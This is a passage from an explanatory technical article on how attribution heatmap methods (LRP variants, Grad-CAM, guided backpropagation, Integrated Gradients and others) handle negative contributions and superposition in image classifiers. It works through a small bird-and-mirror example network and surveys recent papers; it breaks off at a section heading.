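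These experiments show that superposition can by itself produce strong, matching excitation and inhibition from an irrelevant input. They also show that the sizes of *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ don't indicate whether the inhibition is part of the task, because the pattern is the same either way. The networks had six inputs and at most twelve hidden neurons, so the results don't show how common either kind of inhibition is in a network that classifies photographs.

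### Looking for interference in InceptionV1

Trained classifiers have no such answer key, so Hamblin and colleagues propose an indirect sign of interference. A concept that overlaps with many others should excite and inhibit many neurons in the next layer at once. Useful inhibition should be more selective, so different images should inhibit different neurons. They also expected less interference in early layers, because simple features such as edges appear in almost every photo and so aren't sparse enough for superposition.

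To test this, they took 20 random neurons in a layer and collected the images with the largest attributions for each. They then calculated a uniqueness score by dividing the number of different images by the total number of picks. With 100 images per neuron, there are 2,000 picks, so the score is 1 if no image appears twice and 0.05 if all 20 neurons share the same 100 images.

When Hamblin and colleagues picked images by how strongly each neuron fired, uniqueness stayed near 1 throughout InceptionV1. When they picked by the size of the attributions, it fell substantially in the deeper layers. The neurons there fired for different images, but the same images had large attributions for many of them. Some images were among the top 100 by attribution for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. These mostly showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues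 take this as support for superposition, because an image containing many different things could have affected many neurons without it.

The result is consistent with superposition, but also with other explanations. More than a hundred of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a dog's face may be relevant to many late neurons, including those that distinguish breeds. Also, since each attribution is a slope times an activation, any image that strongly activates a whole layer will tend to have large attributions for every neuron after it. Ruling out these explanations would require comparing concepts that are equally strong and differ only in how much their directions overlap.

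Other evidence on depth is mixed. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* reports that neurons are significantly more polysemantic in layer4, a late layer, than in layer3, which agrees with the fall in uniqueness. But Hesse and colleagues found strong inhibition in both the first and last of ResNet-50's four blocks. They pasted small patches into images that activate a channel and compared the most inhibiting patches with random ones. Average activation was 0.07 with a random patch and 0.02 with an inhibiting one in the first block, and 0.16 and 0.03 in the last. The drop was proportionally much smaller in the two middle blocks, from 0.45 to 0.38 and from 0.24 to 0.18. If superposition is rare in early layers, it can't easily account for the inhibition in the first block. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence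 of simple patterns is already informative there.

### From toy networks to trained classifiers

The toy networks differ from image classifiers in ways that matter for the argument. Their inputs are independent, while the things in photographs often occur together. Training also corrects every output of a toy network directly, whereas a classifier gets feedback only on its classes, not on whether a neuron that detects beaks also responded to a mirror. Elhage and colleagues argue that their toy networks are useful partly because they reproduce known facts about larger networks, such as clean and polysemantic neurons occurring in the same layer. Those facts concern what makes neurons fire. Heatmap readers also need evidence that shared neurons lead to negative weights that correct for them, and there is no comparable check of this in a full-scale classifier.

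One way to check whether connections are useful is to remove them and see whether the loss rises. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for a single-layer network. The connections with the greatest effect on the network's output were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the 70 percent with the least effect barely worsened its predictions. Even if the same holds for classifiers, useless connections could still show up in their heatmaps.

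An easier check is to train the same network twice from different random starting points. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, connections that the task required were similar in both runs, but interference weights differed. If a mirror is blue under "bird" in one image classifier and blank in the other, the blue might therefore come from interference. A mirror that is blue in both could still be a result of interference, because Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap.

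Attribution methods don't solve the problem by themselves. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used several of them to rank the connections in a version of Olah and colleagues' toy network by importance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. The paper's new method ranked even the interference weights by how helpful they were, and the network trimmed this way had a lower loss than the original. The other methods had trouble ranking the interference weights.

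Stevinson and colleagues also partly connect their findings to trained image classifiers. They point out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from only 512 numbers, so some of the class directions must overlap. They then studied adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. In a simple network with a narrow middle layer, the best way to raise class *k* over class *j* is to change each input according to how its direction lines up with **w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Attacks found by trial and adjustment closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Attacks on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, also showed the predicted structure.

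This is evidence that overlap affects trained classifiers' scores in the direction the geometry predicts. But most of those transformers had an artificially narrow layer that forced their classes to overlap. The directions also belong to whole classes, some of which are real alternatives to each other, so it may be reasonable for one to lower another's score. And the attacks activate combinations of concepts that ordinary photos never contain.

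Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, studied cancellation in networks without an added narrow layer. Shu turned each channel in the last stage of four convolutional networks into a picture by passing its activation backwards through the network while adjusting the signal's scale and offset. For photos of birds and pets, Shu then multiplied each picture by its channel's weight for the predicted class and added the results. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each gave a picture of the whole scene, including the background, and only the sum of the two pictures concentrated on the animal.

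The proposed explanation is that each channel's picture *V*ᵢ consists of a shared scene *B*, scaled by *C*ᵢ, plus a remainder *δ*ᵢ that is specific to the channel. The weighted sum for a class is then

Σ *w*ᵢ*V*ᵢ = *B* Σ *w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ

Positive and negative weights can nearly cancel the component that the channels share and leave the part that distinguishes the class. The dominant shared component made up 77 percent of the pictures' energy for birds in one network and 96 percent for pets in another. If this is right, many negative weights in these classifiers subtract what the channels have in common. A map of the negative channels alone would cover the bird as well as its surroundings, and much of it would not be evidence against anything.

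However, the result supports cancellation in general more than the particular case of beaks and mirrors, because shared scenery is different from a neuron with two unrelated meanings. The method may also exaggerate the sharing, since Shu trained the adjustments to reproduce the input photo, which favours pictures of whole scenes. A mild penalty on spread-out pictures made them more concentrated, while the reconstruction stayed about as good. In a vision transformer, the sum of the positive and negative parts showed no such gain in concentration on the animal.

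## What attribution methods do with negative contributions

In the photo of the bird on the car mirror, the mirror scored −1 for "bird" because its score summed its positive and negative contributions along every path. Many heatmap methods instead enlarge, shrink or discard the negative contributions, so the same mirror in the same network can appear blue, blank or red.

Let *x*₁ be the strength of the beak and *x*₂ the strength of the mirror, both 1 in this photo. Then *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2 and *q* = *x*₂ = 1, and the logit is

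*bird* = 2*p* − 3*q* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1

### Keeping the sign

The simplest signed method, gradient times input, applies the slope-times-activation formula of Hamblin and colleagues to the inputs instead of a hidden layer:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

The slope is 2 for the beak and −1 for the mirror, so the scores are +2 and −1. Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the image with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the image:

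*R*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

If the baseline has neither a beak nor a mirror, the mirror's slope is −1 all along the line and its score is again −1.

Other methods need no slopes. Occlusion covers a region and records the change:

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

For the mirror this is 1 − 2 = −1. A region's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect on the logit when the regions are added to an empty image one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The mirror lowers the logit from 0 to −1 when it is added first and from 2 to 1 when it is added after the beak, so its Shapley value is also −1.

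Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a neuron is its relevance. In the basic rule, LRP-ε, a neuron *j* divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum *z*ⱼ:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε*)) × *R*ⱼ

Here *ε* is a small number, with the same sign as *z*ⱼ, that prevents division by zero. If it is negligible, *p* receives 4/1 × 1 = 4 and *q* receives −3/1 × 1 = −3. Half of *p*'s activation came from the mirror, so the mirror gets 2 from *p*. It also gets −3 from *q*, for a total of −1. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) points out that without *ε* this rule is the same as gradient times input in any network built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest value in each small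 area.

All five methods agree here because no ReLU switches on or off between the empty image and the photo. They can disagree even about the sign when one does. Suppose a different logit rises with the mirror signal, but a second neuron takes some of it back once the signal passes 0.5:

*y* = *x*₂ − 1.5 × max(0, *x*₂ − 0.5)

At *x*₂ = 1 the logit is 0.25. Removing the mirror lowers it to 0, so occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give +0.25. The slope at that point is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so gradient times input and LRP-ε give −0.5. Neither sign is a mistake, because removing the mirror and slightly strengthening it would both lower the logit.

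Transformers add another source of disagreement. Their attention step, which mixes information between parts of the image, multiplies signals that both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that an LRP rule for such products can give different scores for two ways of writing the same calculation. In a small attention model trained on handwritten digits, the two sets of scores were not perfectly correlated. LRP and occlusion (also called leave-one-out) matched in the bird photo, but they may not match in a transformer.

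### Rescaling the negative share

LRP-ε has a practical weakness. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, *z*ⱼ is close to zero and the shares become very large. The αβ rule avoids this by dividing up the positive and negative contributions separately. In the form given by *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), leaving out the stabilizer, it is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*α* [*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ]⁺ / *P*ⱼ − *β* [*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ]⁻ / *N*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

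where [*u*]⁺ is max(0, *u*), [*u*]⁻ is max(0, −*u*), and *P*ⱼ and *N*ⱼ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to neuron *j*. The user chooses *α* and *β* so that *α* − *β* = 1, which keeps the total relevance constant apart from what the biases absorb.

A common choice is *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. In the bird logit, *p* supplies all the positive contributions and *q* supplies all the negative ones. So *p* receives 2 × 4/4 × 1 = 2 and *q* receives −1 × 3/3 × 1 = −1. If the layer below divides relevance in proportion, the beak gets 1 and the mirror gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the mirror is blank in the heatmap.

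The proportional split is an assumption. Nothing inhibits *p* or *q*, so the negative half of the rule does not apply in the lower layer. Using *α* = 2 there would double every score, giving the beak 2 and the mirror 0. The scores would add up to 2, although the logit is 1.

For any *β*, with the proportional split, the mirror's score is

*α*/2 − *β* = (1 − *β*)/2

The result no longer depends on the weight on *q*. The α2β1 rule gives the mirror 0 whether the network's correction is too small or too large, because the user has fixed the ratio of negative to positive relevance in advance. The mirror's relevance is correct only if that ratio matches the network's. In the bird photo the contributions are 4 and 3, so the matching choice is *α* = 4 and *β* = 3. In the photo of the cat beside the car they are 3 and 1.5, so α2β1 gives the correct +3 and −1.5.

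Another rule, LRP-γ, strengthens the positive weights before dividing relevance in proportion:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢⱼ + *γ*[*w*ᵢⱼ]⁺) / Σₖ *a*ₖ(*w*ₖⱼ + *γ*[*w*ₖⱼ]⁺)) × *R*ⱼ

For the mirror, this works out to (2*γ* − 1)/(4*γ* + 1). At *γ* = 0 the score is −1, as with LRP-ε. At 0.25, a common setting, it is −0.25, and at 0.5 it is 0. Above 0.5 the mirror turns red, and its score approaches +0.5 as *γ* grows. So a user can turn the mirror from blue to red by changing one parameter of the explanation, without changing the network.

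### Dropping the negative part

Setting *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 removes the negative term of the αβ rule. Neuron *p* then receives the whole logit of 1 and *q* receives nothing, so the beak and the mirror score +0.5 each. This version is also called the z⁺ rule, and *Playing the Network Backward* notes that it is identical to Excitation Backprop.

Guided backpropagation passes slopes back as an ordinary gradient does, but sets negative ones to zero at every ReLU:

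*r*ₗ = *W*ᵀ [*M* *r*ₗ₊₁]⁺

where *r*ₗ holds the slopes at layer *l*, *W* holds the weights and *M* keeps only the neurons that fired. At the hidden layer of the bird network the slopes are 2 for *p* and −3 for *q*. The method replaces −3 with 0, so only the path through *p* reaches the mirror. After multiplication by the input, the mirror scores +2.

Many maps show the absolute gradient |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which is 1 for the mirror. This measures how sensitive the logit is to a region, but not whether the region raised or lowered it.

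Grad-CAM draws its map at a late convolutional layer, so it needs positions. Treat *p* and *q* as channels, put the beak and the mirror at different spots, and let the network add up each channel over the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, define the map as

*G* = ReLU(Σ *c*ᵥ*B*ᵥ)

where *B*ᵥ is the grid of activations of channel *v* and *c*ᵥ is the slope of the logit with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. Here the two slopes are 2 and −3. The sum is 2 at the beak and 2 − 3 = −1 at the mirror, and the final ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

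Here is how all these methods score the photo:

| Method | Calculation for the mirror | Mirror | Beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 × (−1) | −1 | +2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1 − 0) × (−1) | −1 | +2 |
| Shapley values | average of −1 − 0 and 1 − 2 | −1 | +2 |
| Occlusion | 1 − 2 | −1 | +2 |
| LRP-ε | ½ × 4 − 3 | −1 | +2 |
| LRP-γ, *γ* = 0.25 | ½ × 2.5 − 1.5 | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| LRP α2β1 | ½ × 2 − 1 | 0 | +1 |
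| LRP α1β0 | ½ × 1 − 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 1 × (2 + 0) | +2 | +2 |
| Absolute gradient | \|2 − 3\| | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | max(0, 2 − 3) | 0 | +2 |

The mirror adds 2 to the bird logit through the shared neuron *p*, an error that the network corrects by subtracting 3 through *q*. Grad-CAM adds the two contributions before it removes negative values, so the mirror disappears from the map. LRP α1β0 and guided backpropagation remove negative values first, so they keep only the +2 and show the mirror as red as the beak. Anyone reading that map would conclude that the network treats car mirrors as evidence for birds, even though covering the mirror would raise the bird logit.

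The mirror beside the cat wrongly lowers the cat logit, 3*c* − 1.5*p*. It affects the logit only through *p*, which has a negative weight, so LRP α1β0, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM all give the mirror 0 and hide the error. They also hide the parrot's beak in the other cat photo, which was a good reason to doubt "cat".

Even the colours of a positive-only LRP map depend on the sign of the logit. On a photo of a car door alone, the bird logit is −1. LRP α1β0 passes the whole −1 to *p*, the only neuron with a positive contribution, so the mirror turns blue even though its path through *p* raises the logit. According to *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022), a negative logit reverses the sign of every propagated score without changing the scores' relative strengths.

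Grad-CAM's averaging can itself produce wrong signs. Suppose the later layers use *p* with a slope of +4 where the beak is and −2 where the mirror is. The average is +1, so Grad-CAM shows the mirror as support although its local contribution is −2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues demonstrated a related failure on a trained version of VGG16, an older convolutional network. They fixed some weights at zero so that nothing in the bottom 24 percent of the image could affect the output. The network's top five guesses still included the right class for 87 percent of ImageNet validation images. They then tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. The hidden part of the Grad-CAM map was on average about 22 percent as large as the whole map, measured by the square root of the summed squares. It was exactly zero for HiResCAM, which multiplies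 slope by activation at each position instead of averaging the slopes first.

### Where positive-only rules converge

A worse problem appears in deep networks, where a positive-only rule can give nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues proved why in 2020. Passing relevance back through one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. Under the z⁺ rule every entry of that matrix is zero or positive, so a heatmap comes from a long product of non-negative matrices:

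*C* = *Z*₁⁺ *Z*₂⁺ … *Z*ₖ⁺

Their theorem says that such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form *cγ*ᵀ for two fixed vectors *c* and *γ*. It assumes that the sequence of matrices has a limit, and it excludes limits with a zero column or with two columns at right angles. Whatever relevance vector *v* arrives from the top of the network, the result is then

*Cv* = *c*(*γ*ᵀ*v*)

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class being explained can change the overall strength or sign of the map but not its pattern, which is always *c*.

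The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix all point into the same corner of the space and span a cone. Each column of the product of two such matrices is a sum of the first matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. Each further layer narrows the cone until only one direction is left.

This happens even with two neurons per layer. Suppose each neuron passes two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron below it and one-third to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the first neuron is split ⅔ to ⅓ after one layer, 5/9 to 4/9 after two, and 14/27 to 13/27 after three. Relevance that starts on the second neuron gives the same fractions in reverse. After ten layers, both starting points give an even split to four decimal places, so the map no longer shows which neuron the relevance started on.

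Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely relevance vectors converge in practice. For 200 ImageNet images, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and passed these back through VGG16 and ResNet-50. For nearly all the rules they tested, vectors that began in unrelated directions ended with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. With LRP α1β0 on VGG16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photo were almost indistinguishable. Convolutions slow the convergence because relevance passes only between neighbouring positions, but the convergence in ResNet-50 was still considerable.

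Sixt and colleagues argue that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence, but it isn't always enough. LRP α2β1 also converged in their tests. With much larger values of α and β, such as α5β4, LRP converged less on VGG16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values avoided convergence but made the maps rather noisy. Gradients, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

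Two partial remedies existed at the time. One used signed LRP in the last, fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The other explained the difference between a class and competing classes. Sixt and colleagues found that both made the maps more sensitive to the class but did not remove the convergence in the lower layers.

When a neuron is shared, convergence means that a mirror marked red in a z⁺ map may have nothing to do with birds. In the small network, any class whose only positive weight is on *p* gets a map with equal amounts on the beak and the mirror, whatever its other weights are. In a deep network, this can happen even to classes with quite different positive weights.

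Different calculations can also produce similar heatmaps. *Playing the Network Backward* treats attribution as a set of weighted paths through the network, and proves that a gradient is the difference between two non-negative totals. For the mirror, these totals are 2, from the path through *p*, and 3, from the path through *q*. The paper also compares trained networks with copies whose weights have been partly randomized, and finds that the distributions of paths differ clearly even where the heatmaps stay similar.

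### Separating the positive and negative streams

The two totals can also be computed directly. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two parts, *g* and *h*, whose weights are all non-negative, so that the original output is

*f* = *g* − *h*

Both parts are monotone, which means that raising an input to either one never lowers its output. The split relies on the identity

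max(0, *a* − *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*

which lets each ReLU neuron carry its excitation and its inhibition forward separately instead of subtracting them on the spot. It needs no retraining and leaves the predictions unchanged. For the bird on the car mirror, *g* is 4 and *h* is 3. These are the excitation and inhibition that Hamblin and colleagues call *E*⁺ and *E*⁻, but the split carries them through the whole network instead of computing them at one layer.

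A map of *g* alone is a positive-only map. Its slopes are 2 for both the beak and the mirror, because the correction through *q* is in *h*. The two streams together therefore keep the information about the mirror, but only a heatmap that uses both can show it.

Zimmermann and Loho build three methods on the split. SplitGrad shows the slopes of a stream, SplitCAM multiplies them by activations, and SplitLRP runs LRP through both streams. To keep the numbers in a deep network from becoming enormous, SplitGrad and SplitCAM subtract a fraction *s* of the absolute weights from the slopes. At *s* = 0.5 the slopes are proportional to those of the original network, and at *s* = 0 they are the slopes of the stream alone.

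This parameter also decides the mirror's colour. For the positive stream at the last hidden layer, the slopes are 2 − 2*s* for *p* and −3*s* for *q*. SplitCAM then gives the beak 2 − 2*s* and the mirror

(2 − 2*s*) − 3*s* = 2 − 5*s*

The mirror is blue at *s* = 0.5, blank at 0.4 and red at 0.3. Zimmermann and Loho used 0.4 for VGG16 and 0.3 for ResNet-18. The color changes at exactly 0.4 because of the round numbers in the example, but it will change at some value of *s* wherever a correction overshoots. SplitLRP starts from the output of *g* and, without the numerical adjustments, gives the mirror +2.

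Zimmermann and Loho tested the methods on 566 ImageNet images with outlines drawn around the objects. One measure, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On VGG16, SplitCAM passed in 93.8 percent of cases, compared with 88.7 percent for guided backpropagation, the best of the older methods. On ResNet-18, SplitCAM was level with the best older method, at 97.2 against 97.1 percent, while SplitLRP passed in only 58.7 percent of cases. The scores vary a lot with the layer at which the map is drawn, and they chose layers using a separate set of 50 images.

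These results don't show that the streams separate good reasons from interference. The main experiments include no test on polysemantic neurons. The 93.8 percent figure was scored after taking absolute values, so a strongly blue region counted as highlighted. In slides about the work, Zimmermann and Loho say that people often regard the signs in attribution maps as "meaningless".

They found a clearer division of labour in small networks trained from the start as a difference of two convex networks. These networks classified handwritten digits, and *h* received the image with black and white swapped. The slopes of *g* then picked out strokes that were present, and those of *h* picked out strokes that were missing. The design of these networks encouraged the negative stream to take on this interpretable role, but splitting an ordinary trained network does not guarantee that it will have one.

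### Negative values in vision transformers

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep negative values for a different purpose. They want a heatmap to show why a vision transformer rejects other classes as well as why it picks one. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and collects information from them in a summary vector, which it uses to classify the image. Their method, BiCAM, gives patch *n* the score

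*M*ₙ = Σ *A*ₙ × ⟨*v*ₙ, *g*⟩

Here *A*ₙ is the attention weight on the patch, *v*ₙ is the vector of information taken from it, and *g* is the slope of the class score with respect to the attention output for the summary vector. The sum runs over the attention heads and the last two-thirds of the layers. The calculation uses no ReLU. BiCAM is therefore related to gradient times input, but it softens the attention weights and adds up several layers, so its scores need not sum to the logit.

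In one of Su and Luo's examples, the heatmaps for "bulldog", "car mirror" and "traffic light" each show the named object in red and the other objects in blue. Su and Luo read the blue as suppressive evidence, but a blue mirror under "bulldog" could also come from a shared neuron, like the one under "goldfinch".

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with other methods on three datasets, using a twelve-layer transformer. They scored overlap as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.54 and the next best method, AG-CAM, scored 0.52. But only 59 percent of the area BiCAM highlighted was on the object, compared with 83 percent for AG-CAM.

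Part of the reason may be how they turned the maps into outlines. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. If the highest score is +2 and the lowest is −3, a blank patch with a score of 0 becomes 0.6 and counts as highlighted. This trade-off disappeared on VOC, a dataset of scenes with several objects, where they evaluated positive and negative scores separately. The positive part had an overlap of 0.37 with the target objects, again slightly above AG-CAM, and a precision of 61 percent, compared with 59 for AG-CAM.

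Su and Luo also compared the negative part with the outlines of the other objects in the scene. The overlap was 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO, another dataset of everyday scenes. So the blue regions fall partly on competing objects and aren't just noise. The overlap can't show whether shared neurons caused the blue, though, because a mirror that turned blue through interference would raise the score just as much as one that turned blue for a good reason. They report no test on polysemantic neurons.

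In a second test, Su and Luo checked whether the scores match the model's behaviour. They blanked out the 196 patches one by one, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two accuracy curves. BiCAM had the largest gap on all three datasets. Its gap was 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.46 on VOC, compared with 0.37 and 0.43 for AG-CAM. Since the order runs from most positive to most negative, a method does better on this test if it ranks harmful patches below irrelevant ones, which it can't do if it gives both a score of 0.

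They also propose the ratio of total positive to total negative score as a sign of adversarial attacks. Attacks raised the ratio by 0.61 on average, and it distinguished attacked from clean images with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 would be guessing. But they define the measure as the difference between an attacked image and its clean original, and a detector in practical use wouldn't have the original.

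### The case for positive-only maps

Signed maps are often hard to read. Nam and Lee left Integrated Gradients and similar methods out of a visual comparison because the positive and negative scores were too scattered and overlapping to judge. They trace a related problem to the αβ rule. In a photo of a dog and a cat, they passed relevance for "dog" back once through the positive weights and once through the negative ones, and the two maps looked almost alike. Strongly active neurons received most of the relevance both times. Subtracting one map from the other removes much of what they share and can leave a weak or confusing remainder. Shu's pictures of the positive and negative channels overlapped similarly.

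Positive-only maps are also more stable. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied what happens when a user averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, a common way to reduce noise. They write the αβ rule with *α* = 1 + *β* and call it LRP-β. If the relevance at the output is 1, then after passing back through *t* layers with *β* above zero, the scores satisfy

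sum of positive scores ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + *β*)ᵗ

sum of negative scores ≥ −2ᵗ⁻¹*β*(1 + *β*)ᵗ⁻¹

For *β* = 0, no score is negative and the total lies between 0 and 1. The proof goes layer by layer. A positive score in one layer can add at most (1 + *β*) times itself to the positive total in the layer below. A negative score can add at most *β* times its size, because passing negative relevance through a negative contribution makes it positive. In the bird network with *β* = 1, the first step gives *p* a relevance of 2 and *q* a relevance of −1, exactly at the limits.

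The limits grow quickly with depth when *β* is above zero. For *β* = 1 and ten layers, positive scores can total as much as 524,288 and negative ones as little as −262,144. The number of copies needed to guarantee a given precision grows with the square of the possible range. That range is 1 at any depth for *β* = 0, but 12 for *β* = 1 and two layers, so the guarantee then needs 144 times as many copies. These are worst cases, and real maps settle with far fewer copies.

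Binder and colleagues checked this with 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, including ResNet-50 and a transformer. For each image, they averaged the maps from two separate batches of noisy copies and measured how far apart the averages were. On ResNet-50, with 100 copies per batch and the maps scaled to equal size, the averaged gradients were 3.1 times as far apart as the averages for *β* = 0, and 1.3 times as far apart as those for *β* = 1. With 25 copies the figures were 2.2 and 1.0, so *β* = 1 had no advantage over the gradient. Dropping negative relevance (*β* = 0) made the averages converge faster.

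The limits contain no weights, whereas the limit for gradients grows with the size of the weights in every layer. Binder and colleagues regard this as robustness, and use it to explain why randomizing a network's upper layers changes LRP maps so little. Sixt and colleagues take the same lack of change as a sign that the maps don't explain the decision. The mirror gives some support to the second reading, because its score under LRP α2β1 stays at 0 whether the weight on *q* means that the mirror raises or lowers the bird logit. At least some of the stability therefore comes from leaving out something the network computes.

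Binder and colleagues presented *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* at a computer vision conference in June 2026. Its supplement adds a test in which they covered the most relevant regions first and tracked how the prediction changed. The maps did worse when *β* was too high or when *γ* in LRP-γ was too low. In one transformer example, *γ* = 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable. At *γ* = 1,000, the mirror in the bird photo scores almost exactly +0.5. A setting that finds the most important regions well may therefore show a shared neuron's error as support. The main experiments measure how quickly averages settle and do not test polysemantic neurons.

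Positive-only maps also often locate objects better. In Zimmermann and Loho's comparison on VGG16, the highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 88.7 percent of cases for guided backpropagation, 79.7 percent for Integrated Gradients and 71.6 percent for occlusion. This is a good reason to use guided backpropagation for a rough outline of the object, but a weaker reason to trust the map as an explanation. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG16's last layer with random numbers, and the bird network's −3 is also in its last layer.

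## How the choice of score changes the sign

So far, the target score has been a single logit, usually the one for "bird". But a classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so its prediction depends on how the logits compare. A region that lowers the bird logit can still favor a "bird" prediction if it lowers the logits of competing classes more.

The mirror in the bird photo does this. Suppose "bird" and "cat" are the only two classes. With *p* = 2, *q* = 1 and no cat in the photo (*c* = 0), the bird logit is 1 and the cat logit is 3*c* − 1.5*p* = −3. The difference between them is

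*bird* − *cat* = 3.5*p* − 3*q* − 3*c* = 4

The beak scores +3.5, all through *p*. The mirror scores +3.5 through *p* and −3 through *q*, for a total of +0.5. The mirror scored −1 for the bird logit alone, so the new target score changes it from blue to red.

Both signs describe the network correctly. Removing the mirror raises the bird logit from 1 to 2, but it raises the cat logit more, from −3 to −1.5, so the probability of "bird" drops from 98.2 to 97.1 percent. We learn little from either sign about how mirrors relate to birds. The +0.5 is the difference between two errors. The bird logit's correction overshoots by 1, and the mirror lowers the cat logit by 1.5 because it activates the beak neuron.

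### The same amount added to every logit

Softmax gives class *k*, with logit *z*ₖ, the probability

*P*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Adding an amount *δ* to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(*δ*), which cancels. The amount can vary from image to image, so it can be a multiple of a neuron's activation. Add 1.5*q* to both logits:

*bird* = 2*p* − 1.5*q*

*cat* = 3*c* − 1.5*p* + 1.5*q*

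This network gives every photo the same probabilities as the old one, but the mirror in the bird photo now scores +0.5 for "bird" and 0 for "cat". Adding 1.5*q* to both logits changes no predictions, so it doesn't fix the penalty on mirrors as adding it to the cat logit alone did, but it removes the blue patch from the cat heatmap just as well. Only the score for *bird* − *cat* is unchanged, at +0.5.

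Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, built such a pair on top of a real network. They froze everything below the last layer and compared two last layers whose weights differed by the same vector for every class, so the two made identical predictions. The test images were mosaics of pictures from different classes. With one last layer, 65.7 percent of the positive LRP scores fell on the right picture, and with the other, 11.9 percent did.

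The same trick can be used to sabotage heatmaps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that every logit also depends on the activations in one corner of the image. Grad-CAM maps of a soccer ball became strongly distorted when the target was a logit, but did not change when it was a probability. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh describe an extreme case they call sign collapse, in which subtracting a large enough constant from all the weights of the last layer turns every positive weight negative without changing the probabilities.

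The sign needn't be random in an ordinary trained network. The usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't favour one version over another, but many training runs also include a penalty on large weights, and this penalty can favour one. The sum of the squared weights on a neuron is smallest when those weights average zero across the classes. In the example, this gives *p* weights of 1.75 and −1.75 and *q* weights of −1.5 and 1.5, and the mirror would score +0.25 for "bird". The sign may therefore depend on the weight penalty, which has nothing to do with birds or mirrors.

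Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids the problem, but at 98.2 percent the softmax curve is almost flat, and the slope of the probability with respect to the mirror is only about 0.009. Methods based on slopes therefore get little signal from the probability when a network is confident, which is why people usually explain logits.

Another solution is to train the last layer with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately, so adding a constant to a logit changes that class's probability. Gairola and colleagues found that last layers trained this way gave more class-specific heatmaps across many networks and attribution methods. Oh and Noh keep the original classifier for predictions and train a separate last layer with binary cross-entropy for the heatmaps, then drop its negative weights. This preserves accuracy, but the heatmap is then based on a layer that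 didn't make the prediction. Both methods leave the earlier layers unchanged, so a neuron like *p* still has both its meanings.

### Letting the classes compete

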